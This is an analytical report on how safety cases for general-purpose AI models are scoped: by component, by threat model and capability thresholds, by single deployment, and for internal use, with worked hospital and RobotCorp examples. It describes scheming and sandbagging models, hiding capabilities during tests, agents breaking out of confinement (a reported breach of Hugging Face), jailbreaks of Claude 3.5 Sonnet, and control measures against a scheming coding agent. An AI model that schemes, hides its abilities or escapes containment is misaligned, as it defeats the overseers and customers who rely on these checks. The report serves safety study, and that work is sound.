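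In contract terms, the case relied on an assumption that customers cannot satisfy, because Google's oversight of the model does not come with the product. The criterion was also unsuitable, since Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas the robot company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million.

An inability case with no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers, but Barrett and colleagues expect that such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. A developer could instead argue that its model is safe in any setting because its aims are good, but Barrett and colleagues know of no case that does this. Customers must then design their own controls and prove that they work, which Barrett and colleagues found difficult even in a trial.

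They recommend that developers state the conditions under which a safety claim holds, including what the integrator must do. Developers should also describe how the model fails and how attackers might exploit it, and give reliability figures, so that customers don't have to discover this themselves. They should present capability results in a way that helps customers judge how capable an adversary their controls must withstand, and identify the configuration each result applies to.

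No developer appears to have published a component safety case as a research paper since then, although one could exist on a company's website or in a private agreement with a customer. System cards contain some of the evidence such a case would need, but developers do not offer them as contracts.

### What the EU AI Act makes developers tell integrators

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation, and keep it up to date, for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these companies need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. The developers' documentation duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets, which might include details a safety engineer would want.

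Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the developer intends for the model, the types of system it can go into, the acceptable use policies, and how the model interacts with other hardware and software. This would help the hospital with assumptions like A1 and A2, but the annex does not require anything like G. Article 53 puts the model's evaluation results in separate documentation, which regulators can request. The hospital might therefore learn that the developer intends the model for summarising without learning how often its summaries are wrong. The general duty to explain limitations could be read as covering error rates, but the minimum list doesn't mention them.

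The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary Code of Practice, adds some detail through a form that marks each item as being for regulators, integrators or both. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, developers who sign the code give integrators the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The form also includes a unique model name and a list of the public versions that the documentation covers. The hospital could then record which version it tested, but the developer could still change the model without changing its name.

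Teichmann (2026) argues for dividing duties under the Act according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A4 belongs to the developer and A1 to the hospital under the control criterion.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that the duty to inform integrators does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. A hospital that downloaded an exempt model might receive less documentation, but it could keep the same weights indefinitely and check A4 itself.

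## Scoping the argument by threat model

A component contract guarantees one behaviour and leaves the customer to work out which harms could follow. Most developers of the most capable models start from the harms instead. They list a few severe ones and write a threat model for each, which describes who or what could cause that harm through the AI model, and by what steps. For example, a man with no training in cybersecurity might use a model to find a flaw in a water company's software and write a program that exploits it, then shut off the pumps. The developers then argue that their model does not enable any of these harms in any realistic setting.

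### Few harms in every context

A developer that scopes its safety argument by threat model takes one harm at a time and addresses it across every context in which people use the model. For biological weapons, say, it argues that the model cannot help anyone make them, whether in a hospital, in a school or on a criminal's own computer. The hospital that wants discharge letters would instead start from a single context, its four wards, and work through all the hazards it can identify there.

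In a classical safety argument, the claim is that the risk from every identified hazard is acceptable in a given environment. In an argument scoped by threat model, the claim is that the model does not enable any of a short list of harms in any realistic environment.

Even together, the two arguments leave most of the grid empty. With 20 harms and 50 contexts, there are 1,000 cells. A developer's argument about three harms covers 150 of them, and the hospital's argument covers 20, three of which overlap with the developer's. The remaining 833 include a wrong prescription in another hospital's letters, which is not the kind of catastrophe that developers list. Developers could object that the cells aren't equally important, because one engineered pandemic might kill more people than all the wrong prescriptions combined.

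The threat-model claim does take account of context, because whoever makes it argues that the model is too weak even in the context that would suit an attacker best. Clymer and colleagues imagine that the developer has published the weights and removed every restriction. If the man can't attack the water company with an unrestricted model, he can't do it through the hospital's letter tool either.

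### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types:

- Inability: the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: measures outside the model, such as monitoring, prevent it from causing harm that it could otherwise cause.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
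- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

They expect developers to rely on arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness, roughly in that order, as models become more capable. Only the argument from inability holds regardless of who has the model. The other two assume that the developer has kept the weights secure, since a thief could run the model without the monitoring or train the good behaviour away. A company that publishes its weights must therefore rely mainly on inability.

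Trustworthiness is also hard to establish by testing. Users will send a model far more inputs than testers can, so a rare input that makes it misbehave badly may first appear after deployment. Clymer and colleagues think cautious arguments of this type will probably need fundamental research advances.

They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect these tests to work poorly for very powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the abilities that an inability argument must rule out, such as earning enough money online to keep copying itself.

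### From a harm to a test score

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which claims a very low yearly chance of a mass-casualty event, rests on capability red lines, which are levels of ability the model must not reach. Experts help choose the red lines, and the developer tests whether the model stays below them. The evidence also includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how far better prompts and scaffolds could raise the model's abilities after release.

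Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to explain why a model below the thresholds in the developer's own policy is safe enough, not just show that the model is below them. If a company set its threshold at designing a new virus without human help, its models could stay below it for years while helping people make known viruses.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) examines one harm in much more detail. It uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary capabilities. One branch of the argument is as follows.

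| Step | Claim | Support | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it | Separate arguments about conventional and novel attacks | Harm from a novel attack could outpace the developer's response |
| Capability | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Published research on threats, advice from outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
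| Proxy task | The model stays below set scores on two suites of puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | Experiments with people, expert estimates | Developers may prefer tasks that the model does badly |
| Test result | The model stayed below those scores in a given test set-up | Test records, independent review | Attackers may have better tools or data than the testers |

A proxy task is a safe, measurable stand-in for the dangerous activity. The puzzles here are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

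To choose the pass mark, testers need to know how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 5 per cent of the puzzles and apprentices solve 30 per cent. If non-experts reach 30 per cent with the model's help, they are in effect performing as apprentices, and the claim fails. Goemans and colleagues would prefer to set these marks by experiment, but warn that volunteers in a study may not be as determined as real criminals.

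They also distinguish uplift studies, in which people attempt the puzzles while chatting with the model, from automated tests, in which an agent built on the model attempts them alone or with hints from a tester. A developer may need both, because a criminal with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than he would by chatting.

Developers should test at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This reasoning holds if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. But a model may write a complicated program in seconds and then get stuck on a web form, so the easiest route for a person working alone may not be the easiest for a person with a model.

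Unlike Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the template has no numerical limit on risk. Goemans and colleagues think a number would make the argument look more rigorous than it can currently be, because nobody can reliably convert a score on puzzles into a probability of harm.

The template relies on the developer's response to new threats as well as on the model's inability. Testers can list conventional attacks from experience, but they can't design a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer must monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when a new threat appears, and be ready to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product, and that nobody can effectively withdraw an open-weight model. So even this inability argument depends partly on how the developer has released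 the model.

### Thresholds in company policies and in law

Developers also scope their safety policies by threat model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's method is close to the template's. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

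OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a High model meaningfully helps novices make known threats. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human intervention once somebody connects it to laboratory equipment.

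The baseline matters as much as the level. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has only the tools available in 2021. If companies instead compared their models with whatever else was on the market, each could point to a rival's equally dangerous model and conclude that its own added no risk.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a similar structure. For each systemic risk, companies that sign it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, though they may add other criteria such as risk estimates. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers, so a company can always try to argue that its model lacks the capabilities that define a higher tier. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

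Most of these thresholds specify an actor, such as a novice or a state laboratory, but not a product or customer. NVIDIA is a partial exception, because its risk categories depend on intended use as well as the model's capabilities and autonomy. Google DeepMind's inability case about scheming is also narrower, covering only the company's internal use.

### How the argument can fail

A threat-model claim covers only the threats on the developer's list, and developers' lists differ. In the 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's three tracked areas do not. Meta's policy covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not the automation of AI research. Companies may have good reasons for a short list. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* promises "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". But requiring measurable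 thresholds also favours harms that testers know how to measure. A slow loss of trust in public information, for example, would be hard to turn into a scored test.

The template by Goemans and colleagues covers people who use a model to attack computers. They left attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they considered speculative in 2024, for later research. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of how much the model helps a non-expert would not have covered this route to harm. Goemans and colleagues had written more generally that uncertainty over whether an analysis is complete is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

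The tests also have to bring out everything the model can do. Clymer and colleagues argue that training the model on human demonstrations of the proxy task might not be enough, because the model might be able to do the task by a method the demonstrators didn't use, or the training data might be too small or too uniform. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training to hide what it can do. Goemans and colleagues add that a government with a private collection of software flaws could use it to train the model better than the testers did.

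A margin of safety allows for such mistakes. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far the model is from being able to do the real task. A model that fails at the easiest version has a wide margin, but the developer can't assume that the next model will too. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 27 per cent of a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 per cent in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity.

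The argument holds only if a model that can't do the proxy task also can't enable the harm. This is plausible if the task is a necessary step in the attack and easier than the whole attack. It is less plausible for one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, a set of questions about developing biological weapons on which a dangerous model would score above 50 per cent. A skilled biologist might need help with only one of those questions, and a model that fails the test could still answer it.

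The link can also fail when a model changes the number of attacks rather than their difficulty. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template measures skill, and that AI might also enable larger or more frequent attacks. For example, a model that can't solve hard security puzzles could still write phishing emails in large numbers.

Once GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent on those challenges, they were no longer good evidence of inability. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, however, since someone who can solve puzzles may still be unable to break into a guarded network. The developer could look for a harder proxy task, but it would have to explain why failing the new task shows inability when passing the old one didn't show ability.

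The template treats each claim as simply true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the claims and carrying them through the argument. Suppose the case needs six claims: that the list of threats is complete, that the developer chose the right routes, that the tasks are suitable, that the pass marks are right, that the tests brought out the full ability, and that nobody made a serious error in running them. If each is 95 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is

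> 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

This limits how much confidence the argument alone can provide. It does not mean that the model has a 26 per cent chance of being dangerous, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness has a gap.

### When the model acquires the ability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the Critical level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

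OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra could do these things, but an inability argument fails once tests can no longer rule them out. Meanwhile, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework offered limited guidance for this situation. It required safeguards for Critical models even during development, but the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that it did not specify the response. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the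 urgency to Astra and the Hugging Face breach, and described work on safeguards across all stages of training.

In September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and limited its strongest cyber functions to selected testers. It can no longer argue that Astra is too weak to enable a serious attack in any realistic setting, so it now has to defend three claims about the operating context: that members of the public can't get past the safeguards, that the selected testers won't misuse their access, and that nobody can steal the weights.

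One consequence is that the number of attackers begins to matter. If a model can't help with an attack at all, a million attempts are as harmless as one. Suppose instead that the model can help and that safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. With 200 attempts a year, the chance that at least one gets through is

> 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

With 2,000 attempts it is about 86 per cent, although neither the model nor the safeguards have changed. Restricting access can therefore reduce the risk without improving the filters. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't learn from one another. If one publishes a method that works, many more attempts may succeed.

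Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons, but not its second, which concerns new ones. As with Mythos 5.1, it can therefore argue from inability only for new weapons. That argument applies in every context, whereas the argument for known weapons applies only where the safeguards are running. Calling Opus 5.5 "safe with respect to biological weapons" would hide this difference.

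In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company introduces safety cases and reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As access grows, the model's own behaviour and controls in the wider system become more important. The company has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more time to meet its safety standards.

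### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins et al. argue that developers and their allies use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Papers such as those by Buhl et al. and Clymer et al. recommend safety cases partly because older industries use them successfully. If the AI versions leave out the techniques those industries rely on, that success is no longer a reason to trust them. This is an objection to the justification for using safety cases, and an inability claim could still be true even if the safety case for it left out those techniques.

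Feakins and colleagues' objection to the choice of harms is more serious. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by its size, for example billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. In a longer preprint of their own paper, Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, in which developers give a system the wrong objective, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, or when people could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths. They also ask who should decide.

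Safety engineers usually identify a hazard first and then estimate its severity, whereas a developer who starts from catastrophes uses severity to decide what to examine. If an agent with a badly specified goal deletes a customer's files, the incident is far from catastrophic and may never enter the developer's analysis, although the same fault in a more capable agent could be disastrous. Engineers who keep a hazard log, a running record of hazards and what has been done about them, would be more likely to notice the connection between the minor incident and the potential disaster.

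Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should follow a system through its whole life, and they apply this view in a case study with two hazardous events. They write it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the top-level goal has slots for the system, the catastrophic impact and the operational context. The argument for each event covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

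For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the developer first removes dangerous material from the training data, then trains the model further to make it less likely to reveal any dangerous information it still learned. The developer also gives access only to verified users and monitors the model's outputs after release. For deceptive alignment, the controls include training methods meant to make the model's stated reasoning more faithful, inspection of its internal workings to detect when it recognizes a test, and a second model that monitors it for deception. Many of the results are placeholders such as "X%", because the case study is a pattern for an argument and does not describe a real model.

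The pattern's goals are that the developer has sufficiently controlled each risk, so, unlike an inability argument, it doesn't fail when a model acquires a dangerous ability. After the events of 2026, this structure looks more durable. It also requires the developer to explain what it did about a problem that testing alone might have missed.

But the case study offers less of an alternative on scope. Its hazardous events are two severe harms of the kind developers already list, and Feakins and colleagues note that "hazardous event" seems to correspond to "threat model". Their two examples of an operational context are a critical transport system and public access through an API. On a railway, for example, engineers would also want to know whether the model could misread a signal or send two trains onto the same track, and neither hazardous event covers these failures. Anyone who used the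 transport system as the operational context would need to redo the hazard analysis, starting from that system.

Buhl, Goemans and their colleagues already answer part of the criticism in their papers. Buhl and colleagues recommend building a safety case during development and updating it after release, though Feakins and colleagues consider the discussion brief. Goemans and colleagues present their template as a building block because they don't think a complete safety case for such a model is feasible yet. The review process that OpenAI described in November also partly covers the whole life of a system, as the critics wanted.

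The best argument for a broad scope is that an attacker chooses the context. A perfect safety case for the hospital's letter tool wouldn't stop someone who wants to attack the water company, because he could open an account somewhere else. Even a thousand such cases wouldn't stop him if one product had weak controls. Only a claim that covers every way of accessing the model addresses this threat, and the developer is in the best position to make it. This argument is convincing for deliberate misuse, especially while the developer can still show that the model is unable to help with the attack. It doesn't help with accidents, where nobody is choosing the context. A doctor who forgets to update the prescription list isn't following a plan that a threat model could describe, so somebody has to study how the hospital works to find that hazard.

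## Scoping the argument to one deployment

Some safety engineers propose that each company using a general-purpose model should argue only that its own configured system is safe in its own setting. A hospital, for example, would argue that its letter-writing tool is safe on four wards, with its own prompt, checks and doctors, and would claim nothing about the same model in a law firm.

How much work this takes depends on the use. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that an organisation needs no formal process for generating clip art. An organisation that wants summaries of medical results, however, has to foresee the likely failures, take steps to prevent or catch them, and monitor whether those steps work. Alexander calls this building a wider "system" around the tool. He warns that the effort may be closer to developing custom software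 than to using a vendor's program, and that a use that went well in a prototype may prove unviable. He expects most organisations will not manage this work alone.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by engineers at York, presents a modular template for a whole safety argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The template links social claims to technical ones and starts from hazards, as older industries do. Each module has a top claim. The entries for the letter tool are illustrations.

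| Module | What the author claims | For the letter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected | Patients who need an interpreter do not bear more of the risk than others |
| System | The AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life | Letters do not lead patients to take the wrong drugs |
| Model for a specific purpose | The model meets the safety requirements that the system argument gives it, in the defined environment | With the hospital's prompt, the model rarely leaves out a prescribed drug |
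| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | The supplied model does not hide its behaviour during tests |

Engineers derive the requirements from the top down, starting with the hazards, which give them a basis for judging whether a score is good enough. The York engineers illustrate this with a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the satellite service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and detect 95 per cent of the active fires it photographs in its area. Another hazard is a false alarm that sends fire crews to the wrong place, so false alarms must not exceed the current service's average of 52 a month.

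The ethics module is at the top because some risks are acceptable only if the people who bear them also benefit. Whoever writes it has to show that no group bears risk without benefiting, and that the system does not entrench inequalities.

The system module starts from how people actually work, which can differ from the written procedure. In a study of intensive care, the procedure required nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion. In an emergency, or when the doctor was too busy, they sometimes gave the drug on a spoken instruction and got the prescription later. An AI system that waited until the prescription was on the computer would follow the procedure but might delay urgent treatment. The discharge tool has a similar problem, because it relies on a prescription list that may lag behind what the staff have done.

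The York engineers emphasise context and hold that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own, but some capabilities worry them in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. They would not label these capabilities safe or unsafe. They want developers to show with high confidence that the model does not exhibit them, and they want somebody to assess the safety risk as soon as the context is known. So even a safety argument for one hospital includes a module on these capabilities, which the developer has to write because the hospital can't.

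In *What's Your Context*, Feakins and colleagues build on the BIG argument for companies that put closed-source models into safety-critical products. They warn that the complex process of developing these models can exceed the limits of established assurance methods, which are tied to a specific context. This affects the module for a specific purpose, much of which justifies the choice of training and test data. A hospital that uses a model over the internet has never seen the training data. It can justify its own test letters, but it has to leave the part on training data blank or ask the supplier.

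### A clinical hazard with numbers

The York engineers say case studies of actual AI systems are urgently needed. Their most detailed clinical example is a research model, trained by reinforcement learning, for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is not a language model, and the figures come from a comparison on patient cases, not from use on a ward. Still, the example shows how to express a clinical hazard as a number that a safety argument can use.

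The model recommended fluids and doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in vasopressor dose can send a patient's blood pressure dangerously high or low. The engineers counted a change between consecutive doses as large if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians made large changes in 60 of 2,160 instances (about 3 per cent), while the model recommended them in 756 (35 per cent).

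The engineers then gave the model the relative change in dose as an input, and added a penalty to its training:

> λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for small changes and, for large ones, grows with the amount over the threshold. λ sets its weight relative to the other training objectives. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 170 instances, or 8 per cent, which is a big improvement but still almost three times the clinicians' rate. A hospital would have to explain why 8 per cent was acceptable or add another control. It would also need evidence about patients, since the clinicians' 60 large changes suggest that some are necessary.

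A hospital that rents a closed language model has no access to its training, so if it finds that the model makes dangerous dose errors, it has to stop them with safeguards outside the model.

### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and think attention has wrongly shifted to safe AI. In their view, nobody can reliably align an opaque model, so engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and build assurance into the system around it.

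Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective, in contrast to a trustworthiness perspective, which relies on training and safeguards inside the model. They describe a spectrum between the two, based on how much "credit" an engineer takes for the model's good behaviour, meaning how much the safety argument relies on it. The hospital checks doses itself, so it might take no credit for the model's handling of them, but it might take some for the model's grammar.

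Their longer report sets out three strategies for making systems dependable, which can be applied to the letters. Fault avoidance means building a component that doesn't go wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody can currently show this for AI. Fault tolerance means catching an error before it does harm, as when ordinary code compares the doses in a draft with the pharmacy's record. Resilience means recovering after a failure, for example by phoning a patient who has gone home with a wrong letter. It doesn't help when the first failure is too serious to recover from. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend fault tolerance as the main strategy where engineers can define what counts as an error, and rely more on resilience for general-purpose AI.

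How well this works depends on whether anything can check the output. A program can compare two doses, but Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify or check for a coding or research agent, and that people often recognise it only when they see it. The checker may then need AI as well. They suggest a checker that is diverse from the model and demonstrably more reliable, which is hard to achieve when the model is one of the best available.

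### Layers of protection

People who work on AI often call these outside checks guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces work by the university's safety engineers on whether that idea is too simple and how safety engineering could offer more specific strategies for controlling risk. The word "guardrail" suggests a single barrier that either holds or breaks, while safety engineers usually think in terms of layers of protection, each of which stops some of the failures that got through the one before.

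Chemical engineers multiply the layers together. Suppose the model puts a dangerous dose in one draft in 500, the automatic check misses one in 20 of these, the doctor misses one in 5 of the rest, and a pharmacist misses one in 10 of what remains. With these invented figures, the rate of dangerous letters that reach a family doctor is

> 1/500 × 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000

At that rate, 100 letters a day would produce one missed error about every 14 years. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but people adjust to the other layers. If the doctor reads less carefully because the software has already checked the doses, and so misses half the errors, the rate rises to 1 in 200,000 letters, or one every five and a half years.

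*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* treats the safeguards that a developer trains into a model as one of several controls at the technical, system and societal levels, and asks for a justification that the controls together are sufficient. The paper discusses tests by the American and British AI safety institutes in which attackers got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help with potentially harmful requests despite its safeguards. An argument that relied on refusals alone would fail because of this result. The result would matter less to the hospital, because strangers cannot type requests into its letter tool.

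### RobotCorp's coding agent

Barrett and colleagues applied the dependability perspective to RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker. A team of four worked on the scenario for twelve weeks, some playing the safety experts and others the decision-maker. The coding agent in the scenario runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. The top-level claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

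The system boundary includes the model, RobotCorp's scaffold and the permissions it grants, controls on generated code, robot features that limit the damage from bad code, and monitoring for attacks on RobotCorp's other systems. The environment includes the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, the law, the decision-maker and the base Gemini agent as Google supplies it. Gemini is therefore part of both the system and its environment, because RobotCorp argues for the safety of the instance it has configured but takes the underlying model as given.

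With this boundary, RobotCorp can argue from things it controls:

- Software blocks any change to the code that doesn't match an approved requirement or change ticket.
- Several different checking tools run in an environment that the agent can't write to.
- Another check examines all the agent's changes together, in case it has spread an attack over several harmless-looking ones.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change. They don't see the agent's own explanation on their first pass, and neither of them is the engineer who gave it the task.
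- If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws its code from every build.
- Physical limits on the robots hold whatever the code tells them to do.

The argument needs no evidence about the agent's aims because the team assumes the worst, an agent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the whole review process. The argument then depends on how many deliberately harmful test changes the controls catch and whether developers can tolerate the number of false alarms, both of which RobotCorp could measure.

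The chief executive originally planned to use Gemini throughout the company, and the team hoped to rely on Google DeepMind's argument that the model could not scheme successfully. That argument assumed that oversight designed for human employees works as well against an AI system. No one had measured whether this was true, so the team withdrew the assumption. They limited the agent to product development, then expanded the definition of the system to include the process of writing and testing software, how the company learns from problems, and the robots themselves. Barrett and colleagues report that the case was "unmakeable" as first framed and became feasible after these changes.

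The team also changed the question it was deciding, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and tests that a later deployment decision would need. Most of the evidence is still marked as "to be gathered", so the case is a useful account of what RobotCorp would have to prove, but not an example of a company that has proved it.

### What RobotCorp has to trust

Half of the 1 in 10,000 target (1 in 20,000) is allotted to human malice, a quarter (1 in 40,000) to mistakes by the agent, and the last quarter to scheming. The team passed malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project, so three quarters of the target depends on arguments that the trial did not contain. The quarter for scheming has to cover scheming through the robots' code and through other systems, such as paying for unauthorised computing power. But the team's claim about code already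 uses the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for scheming through other systems. The team acknowledges that it has not yet set the allocations and that it did not derive the overall target from anything.

Independence is a weak point here as well. If three checking tools each miss one harmful change in ten, together they miss one in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same changes. They are more likely to miss the same changes if the agent helped write them. The team therefore does not count any tool the agent worked on, and keeps the agent away from the safety case and the review process. For now, only a policy enforces that exclusion, so staff might use the agent there without anyone noticing.

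If the model version, scaffold or permissions change, the agent may only propose changes until it has passed the tests again. The rule is sensible, but to apply it RobotCorp also has to trust Google, its supplier, to announce new model versions.

Another assumption is that the agent can't write to the place where the checking tools run. Barrett and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI agents may break out of this kind of confinement, after which nobody can say where their environment ends. They see the attack as more a failure of security engineering than a new conceptual problem. If they are right, RobotCorp can fix the problem with better engineering, but its safety argument has to include how strong the confinement is.

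The team found further gaps when they compared their work with British government guidance on human insiders. They had searched for hazards inside one well-described company, RobotCorp, but had not considered that the agent might influence employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

### One fault in thousands of products

Limiting a safety claim to a single deployment addresses most of the objections from Dobbe and Khlaaf. RobotCorp's claim specifies a system, a kind of harm, a limit, a setting and a period, and a reviewer can dispute any of them. Nobody has to evaluate the model for every conceivable task.

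A developer may have millions of customers, and if each safety argument covers only one deployment, every customer has to build and justify its own controls. Barrett and colleagues call this a major structural problem. Large hospitals might cope, but a small clinic with the same model and the same blood thinners probably would not.

Even if every customer wrote an excellent safety case, the cases would miss some harms. ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), a response to a European consultation, warns that general-purpose models can become "singular points of failure" whose harms spread to countless applications. The York engineers suggest that dangerous model capabilities might count as a common cause failure, the engineering term for a single cause that makes several things fail together. A well-known example from ordinary software is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike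 that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. Unrelated airlines and hospitals stopped work on the same morning.

Suppose 5,000 companies build products on one model, and each correctly shows that its chance of causing unacceptable harm in the next three months is 1 in 10,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one product causes such harm is

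> 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

and several at once would be very unusual. If all the risk comes from one shared fault, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 5,000 fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both situations, and every company's safety case would look the same in both. But society can usually deal with one failed product, and might not be able to deal with 5,000.

Keeping harm below the limit at each company doesn't keep the total harm below it either. A fault that cost each company $9 million would stay below RobotCorp's $10 million threshold at every one, but the total loss would be $45 billion.

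Shared faults can also undermine each company's fallback plan. A hospital might plan to send patients to a neighbouring hospital if its software fails. This is reasonable unless the neighbour uses the same model and plans to send its own patients to the first hospital, because one fault could then disable the software at both.

At the other extreme, some faults are too rare for any one customer to recognise. At the rate calculated earlier, one dangerous letter in 200,000, a hospital would see one about every five and a half years and could easily blame a tired doctor. A thousand hospitals of the same size would see about 180 a year, enough for somebody with all the records to notice that the same drug kept appearing. But each hospital has only its own records, and the developer, who serves all of them, doesn't learn what happened to the patients.

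It is unclear who should be responsible for the combined risk from all deployments. The BIG template allows several system arguments under one ethics argument, as when an aircraft navigation service has equipment both on the ground and in the air. That works when one organisation is responsible for the whole service, but no organisation has that role for 5,000 unrelated companies. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to concentrate on the deployed system and its application. Yet their longer report also observes that complex systems often fail because the boundary was drawn too narrowly, and a boundary around one deployment is too narrow to address a fault shared by many. The developer could test for faults that would affect many customers at once, and a regulator could require hospitals to pool their incident reports. But a safety case for one deployment gives nobody a reason to collect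 the information that either would need.

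## Internal deployment as an operating context of its own

The hospital and the robot maker depended on information that only their supplier had. A developer that uses its own model internally doesn't have this problem. It might expect to reuse the safety argument it writes for public release, reasoning that if millions of strangers can use the model safely, a few hundred employees can too.

The release argument may not exist yet when internal use begins, because developers usually use a model themselves before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Even when a release argument exists, it describes a different operating context.

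### Configuration, access and applications

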